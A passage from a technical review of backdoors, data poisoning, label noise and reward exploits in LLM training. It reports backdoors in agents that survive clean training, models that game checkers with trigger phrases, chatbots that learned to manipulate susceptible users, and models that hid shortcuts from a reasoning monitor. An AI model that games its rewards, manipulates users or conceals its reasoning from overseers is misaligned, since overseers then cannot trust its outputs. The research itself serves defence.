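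Adding more honest data does little to counteract a backdoor. This could explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, while the theory of whole policies suggests that the share matters. The flips in *SAFER* are an intermediate case because they reverse honest evidence, but only the small part that matters most for safety. Shi and colleagues used a single dataset, so it is unclear whether an attacker facing a larger one would still need 510 flips or would need to flip 0.5% of the labels.

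### What defences can guarantee

Filtering is the most obvious defence. Throwing away a clean document does little harm, so far more false alarms are acceptable in a training-data filter than in a queue that people have to read. If the largest of Souly and colleagues' models trained on about 155 million documents, a filter with an FPR of 0.1% would discard 155,000 clean ones, with little effect on the model. Achieving a high enough TPR is harder. A filter must catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents to leave 100, the number at which the attack failed, and 99% if the attacker plants 10,000. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult, partly because their most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing.

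Shi and colleagues also tried removing preference pairs that seemed to teach the wrong lesson about safety. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and removing more gave smaller gains. The dataset contained ordinary mistakes but no deliberately poisoned data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker.

Some defences are proven to work only against a particular attack. Yang and colleagues' lower bound can serve as a certificate of this kind. If the target requires at least 1,000 flips and the attacker can make only 500, no choice of flips will reach it. The certificate covers one target at a time, in a simplified model, and does not apply to documents that the attacker adds.

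The overseer can get a broader guarantee by dividing the training data into many parts, training a separate judge on each, and taking a majority vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 judges classify an item as bad. If a fixed rule assigns each example to a single part, each example the attacker adds can affect only one judge, so the attacker must add at least 200 to change the verdict. To defend against backdoors, an overseer needs a limit like this one, which is a number of examples rather than a share. But each judge is trained on only a thousandth of the data, so the method is unsuitable for training a large language model.

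Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents still worked after three stages of clean training. Clean examples may do little to remove a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, so training on them never directly corrects the model's response to it.

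A defender can also try to identify the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) finds that a defender needs about as many correctly labelled examples to reconstruct a backdoor as the attacker needed examples to plant it. Such examples are hard to get because the defender doesn't know which inputs set off the backdoor. The defender could also produce usable labels from the model itself, but only for triggers of moderate complexity.

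Developers can close off some poisoning routes entirely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on rewards from fixed rules, such as whether an answer passes a test, there are no outside preference labels to poison. This protects only that stage of training. Hu and colleagues' agents went through this kind of training last, and the backdoor from pretraining survived it.

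Since nobody can be sure that the training data is clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the attack works only if the agent runs a harmful command, so a developer can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, or require a person to approve risky commands. Another AI model can screen the commands, but if it was trained on the same web pages as the agent, it may have the same backdoor.

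## How many wrong labels can a reward signal survive?

An attacker who chooses which training examples to corrupt may need to corrupt only a few hundred. Most wrong labels, however, are accidental, such as those caused by a careless rater or a mistake in an answer key. A model can learn from a signal that contains many accidental errors. Estimates of how many it can tolerate vary widely, partly because researchers use "noise" for several different kinds of error.

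### From judgements to updates

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one that a person preferred, and gives every answer a score that fits these labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind the leaderboards in an earlier section, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. If d is 0, the choice is a coin toss, and if d is 2.2, people prefer A 90% of the time. The reward margin is the average lead of the preferred answer over the other one.

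Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train a language model, commonly by favouring answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker usually replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the program on tests, and gives a score of 1 or 0.

For such a checker, a "positive" is a pass. TPR is the probability that it passes a good answer, FPR is the probability that it passes a bad one, and J is still TPR minus FPR.

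### Why the sign of J matters

A good answer earns an average mark of TPR and a bad one earns FPR. The update divides this lead, J, by the standard deviation of the marks, σ, which gives the gap of J/σ mentioned in the first section. From this Rad and colleagues derive an equation for p, the fraction of answers that are bad. In the simplest case, it is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and if it is negative, they take over. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way, though chance differences between small groups of answers can still push it around.

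If the checker mismarks good and bad answers with the same probability f, then TPR is 1 − f, FPR is f, and J = 1 − 2f. J reaches zero at a flip rate of one half, the same boundary as for a panel of raters who reverse their own verdicts.

Training is slower when J is smaller. Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5, which corresponds to a flip rate of 25%, as it does with no wrong labels. Their equation gives exactly this when half of the model's answers are good. On harder problems, where only 10% might be good, the same flip rate makes training take about three times as many steps, because false passes among the many bad answers increase the spread of the marks.

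In this theory, noise delays learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. There are two exceptions. If a model never produces a good answer to a prompt, training has nothing to reinforce, however accurate the checker is. The second exception arises because developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. With a lower J, it settles at a lower accuracy, so more training can't make up for the noise.

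### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model with three billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems while corrupting the marks at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 steps:

| J | Good answers rejected | Bad answers passed | New problems solved |
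|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction correctly in every row, but the theory predicts speed less well. For a model that starts at 12.8%, the equation implies that training with J = −0.1 should begin about 15 times more slowly than clean training, in the opposite direction. Instead, the model lost almost all of its ability in the time that clean training took to add eight points, so a checker that is only slightly misleading can do a lot of damage quickly. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: as the model got worse, it may have written more answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave these no reward even if they were good, which would have lowered J further.

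The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the kind of error the checker makes also matters. When most answers are bad, a checker that passes 70% of the bad ones gives marks that vary widely but carry little information, while one that rejects 70% of the few good ones still gives reliable passes. By the equation, the model should at first learn more than twice as fast with the second checker, which fits the higher score. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

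### Smaller margins and unchanged accuracy

When developers use a reward model, errors can enter earlier, in the comparisons it learns from. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, after randomly swapping some of the labels. The reward margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% in a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% in one with two billion.

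Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. Flipping 10% of labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% of labels were flipped, and fell to chance only when half were flipped.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the two measures behave so differently. If 90% of people prefer answer A, the formula gives A a lead of 2.2. Flipping 16.3% of the labels lowers the apparent share to 77% and the lead to 1.2. The lead has nearly halved, but accuracy is unchanged because it depends only on the ranking, and A still ranks first.

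Halving every score would leave a group update unchanged, because the update divides by the spread of the scores, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily a worse signal. To test whether the reward models' choices got worse, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked the best of N answers, with N from 1 to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. The picks' advantage over random answers shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than random.

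The scores from all the corrupted reward models still rose as N increased. This would happen even if the scores were pure noise, since the highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watched only these scores would see steady apparent progress even if there was none.

At a flip rate of 50%, the scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. A language model trained on these scores would probably learn to write longer answers.

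### Flips on close calls

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the clear cases, most of the signal survived, but flipping the 30% with the smallest margins, the close calls, almost destroyed it. With the close calls flipped, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, nearly as many as the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were flipped at random.

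This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear case is a bigger mistake. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply a disproportionate part of what a reward model learns. In the Bradley–Terry model, a correctly labelled clear case soon stops affecting the scores, because the reward model already predicts the label. But a wrong label on a clear case should shift the scores a lot in the wrong direction, so Wu's explanation can't be complete.

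The result is worrying because honest mistakes are most likely on close calls. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels in an experiment may therefore do less harm than the same number of mistakes by real annotators.

### Annotators who don't notice a swap

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences that go into these datasets. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed each person the answer they had rejected and said they had selected it. People missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and found it earlier with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of swaps.

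Some participants praised features that only the rejected answer had. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they partly remembered it. Explanations for swapped answers were about as long as the others and took about as much time to write, so neither measure would reveal a swap.

The experiment suggests that asking annotators for reasons is a poor way to find labels that a software bug or an attacker has reversed. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and an ordinary platform would have recorded the choice correctly. The participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons.

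Agreement between people is a better guide to the ordinary error rate. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, and the dataset's researchers had agreed with its annotators on 63%. If every pair had a right answer, and both sides erred independently and equally often, the error rates would be about a third and a quarter, respectively. These are probably overestimates, because some disagreements must be differences of taste. But if an honest label is wrong a quarter of the time, its J is only 0.5, and the formula for panels implies that raters who know the right answers and lie could make the labels uninformative by supplying a third of them.

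Replacing people with AI judges brings other problems. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen an answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. Some models depended on seeing their earlier reasoning to object. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead explicitly pressured the models to change their minds, the median model did so 91% of the time. Models were also more likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their preference had been weak, which again concentrates the errors on close calls.

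### Why the estimates disagree

Three sets of experiments on checkers seem to contradict one another. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that noise did harm at every level tested. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models could tolerate errors on 70% of questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes work by Lv and others in which one model collapsed at a flip rate of 30% while another learned well at 40%.

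| Experiment | Error | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and others | Reversed marks on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% for clean marks |
| Lv and others | Reversed marks on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Wrong answer key for 70% of questions | Qwen, on mathematics and science | Still improved |
| Rahman and colleagues | Wrong answer key for 50% of questions | Llama, and Qwen on graph problems | Clearly worse than with clean keys |
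| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answer key for 10% of questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answer key for all questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 points below clean training |

The studies conflict partly because they define tolerance differently. Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of clean training. A model can improve and still fall short. Rahman and colleagues found that results stayed close to those of clean training in most settings when at most 30% of keys were wrong, which is compatible with a loss of 1.5 points at 10%.

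A wrong answer key is also a different error from a reversed mark. Reversing the marks on a question fails the right answer and passes every wrong one, so J on that question is −1. A wrong key also fails the right answer but passes only the wrong answers that match it. If 40% of a model's wrong answers match, J is −0.4. The average J across questions then reaches zero when 1/1.4, or 71%, of the keys are wrong, compared with 50% for reversed marks. Learning with 70% wrong keys therefore doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, provided that what a model learns on one question carries over to others.

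But wrong keys have the disadvantage of rewarding the same mistake every time. Random errors tend to average out, because the checker may reward a mistake once and penalise it the next time. Zhu and Kang, like Rahman and colleagues, took their wrong keys from models' own mistakes, so training reinforced errors that the model was already inclined to make. A few clean labels can help to correct random errors, as an earlier section explained, but Gupta and Joshi report that one correction designed for random errors failed on these wrong keys even when given the true error rates.

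One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this account. When they used arbitrary numbers as answer keys, almost no answer could match, so J should have been close to zero, but accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. In Rad and colleagues' test, a J of zero had done no harm. Training on meaningless marks can evidently be worse than not training at all, and the equation for p doesn't explain when this happens.

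Some earlier claims that models can learn despite wrong labels rested on faulty data. One study had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers did almost as well as one trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. After a thorough check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. Training on the remainder was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the requested format.

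### The model and the training method

The same label noise affects models differently. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama reached high training scores almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, often through reasoning that didn't support its answer, and they conclude that it was memorising answers. The Qwen models had already been trained on much more mathematics and seemed to rely on methods they had learned from it. They lost this advantage on graph problems, which are rare in training text.

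To test the explanation, Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, it could learn even when 70% of the keys were wrong. So the share of wrong labels that a reward signal can survive depends partly on the model's earlier training.

It is risky to generalise from Qwen models, which Gupta and Joshi found were used in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model. They cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test, so even training with random rewards could bring out answers it had memorised. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems,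 compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

Training details also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe one set of experiments in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues' theory allows noise to lower final accuracy under those conditions. The runs also left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover about six points.

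In another study, reversing every mark in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, but reversing just 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. If groups contain eight answers, reversing 10% of individual marks leaves only 43% of groups unchanged. A single false failure in a group of eight correct answers also has a large effect on the update, because the update scales it by the spread of marks in the group, which is small.

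None of these differences fully explains why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning.

### How selection raises the adversarial share

So far we have assumed that J stays fixed during training. But the model's answers change as it trains, and the checker's error rates depend on which answers it checks.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs exploit a weakness in the scorer and always pass, and that 1% of the other outputs pass on merit. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 exploit the scorer and 99 of the rest pass, so half of what passes is exploitative. In general, if a share ε of outputs exploits the scorer and a fraction a of the others passes, the exploitative share of passes is

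ε / [ε + (1 − ε)a].

A model can stumble on an exploit without an outside attacker. If 1% of its outputs use an exploit that always passes the scorer, and 1% of its other outputs pass, about half of the passing outputs are exploitative. A stricter scorer makes the problem worse if the exploit still works. When 10% of the other outputs pass, 9% of passes are exploitative, and when only 0.1% pass, 91% are. If a developer trains the model to imitate the passing outputs in the first example, about half of its next outputs will exploit the scorer. About 99% of the next round's passes will then be exploitative, unless the other outputs have become much better.

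Reinforcement learning works in the same direction, but more gradually. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each training batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average reward advantage. A behaviour that starts in one output in 10,000 is therefore reinforced a hundredth as strongly as one with the same advantage that starts in one in 100, and takes very roughly 100 times as long to become common. Both quantities can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and together they predicted the spread of behaviours better than frequency alone did.

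A trait can also spread because it often accompanies rewarded behaviour, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simplified model. In that model, a trait can't spread if it doesn't appear in any output. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible.

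Researchers call the general problem reward over-optimisation. Gao and others measured it in 2022 and found that, as optimisation continues, a reward model's score eventually stops tracking the true quality of the answers. Random noise can make selection useless, but in over-optimisation, selection favours answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

### Exploits that spread and errors that don't

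Training can reduce a good checker's J, its pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones, to almost zero even if the checker doesn't change. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the checker passes 95% of them. One answer in 100 is wrong but contains a phrase that guarantees a pass, and the checker passes 1% of the other wrong answers. J is then 0.92. But answers with the phrase always pass, while right answers pass only 95% of the time, so training favours the phrase. If wrong answers containing the phrase grow to 90% of all answers, and half of the rest are right, J is almost zero.

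Gupta and Joshi describe several cases like this:

- In an arithmetic experiment, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. A similar loophole that worked only half the time did not spread, because it offered too small an advantage.
- Some AI judges pass answers that merely open as if they were about to reason. A model that trained against one of these judges ended up writing just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.
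- With another AI judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing at all.

These judges can score reasonably well on ordinary answers. One AI checker in the review wrongly passed 33.6% of bad mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of good ones, giving it a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same test had a J of 0.90, with no false passes. A model could learn from either checker if the errors were random. The AI checker is riskier mainly because a model may discover what the checker's false passes have in common.

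False passes don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 programming tasks, using either the roughly three tests supplied with each task or about 100 additional ones. The supplied tests were weaker and inflated training scores by 8.37 points, but models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 on the gap. False passes did not become more common over 400 steps, or when Zhang doubled the length of training.

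About half of these false passes really were wrong programs, so over-strict additional tests can't fully explain the stability. A more likely reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task won't help on another, whereas "Thought Process:" works everywhere. A wrong program that passes also gets no more reward than a correct one, so training doesn't favor it. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that works on many tasks.

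An exploit can succeed even if it works on only a few judges. In 2024, Williams and others trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a small minority of whom rewarded manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving normally with the rest. If 2% of users have a J of −0.8 and the others have a J of 0.8, the average is 0.77, which looks healthy. But a model that can tell the two groups apart learns separately from each, so it learns the wrong behaviour for the small group.

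### Checking what gets rewarded

Developers can look for exploits by measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training. They cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's bad answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date.

Auditing the outputs that passed also helps. If 1% of all outputs exploit the scorer, an auditor must read about 300 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit. If half of the passing outputs are exploitative, reading five random passing outputs is enough. This works only if the auditor can recognise an exploit that fooled the scorer.

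Once a model has learned an exploit, occasional accurate marks may not remove it. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough when the faulty one only held back progress. Preventing a collapse caused by the exploit required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. Retraining an AI judge to reject the exploits researchers had found prevented all the collapses caused by exploits, but a fresh search found new exploits that fooled the judge 9% to 31% of the time.

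### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to take a shortcut. Penalising such plans selects for shortcuts that don't appear in the reasoning, as well as for fewer shortcuts.

Google found this effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which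 suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

According to the selection formula, this pressure raised the silent share as much as keeping every silent shortcut and discarding 78% of the openly described ones would. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled.

For a monitor that relies on such admissions, the highest possible true positive rate fell from 89% to 64%. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.
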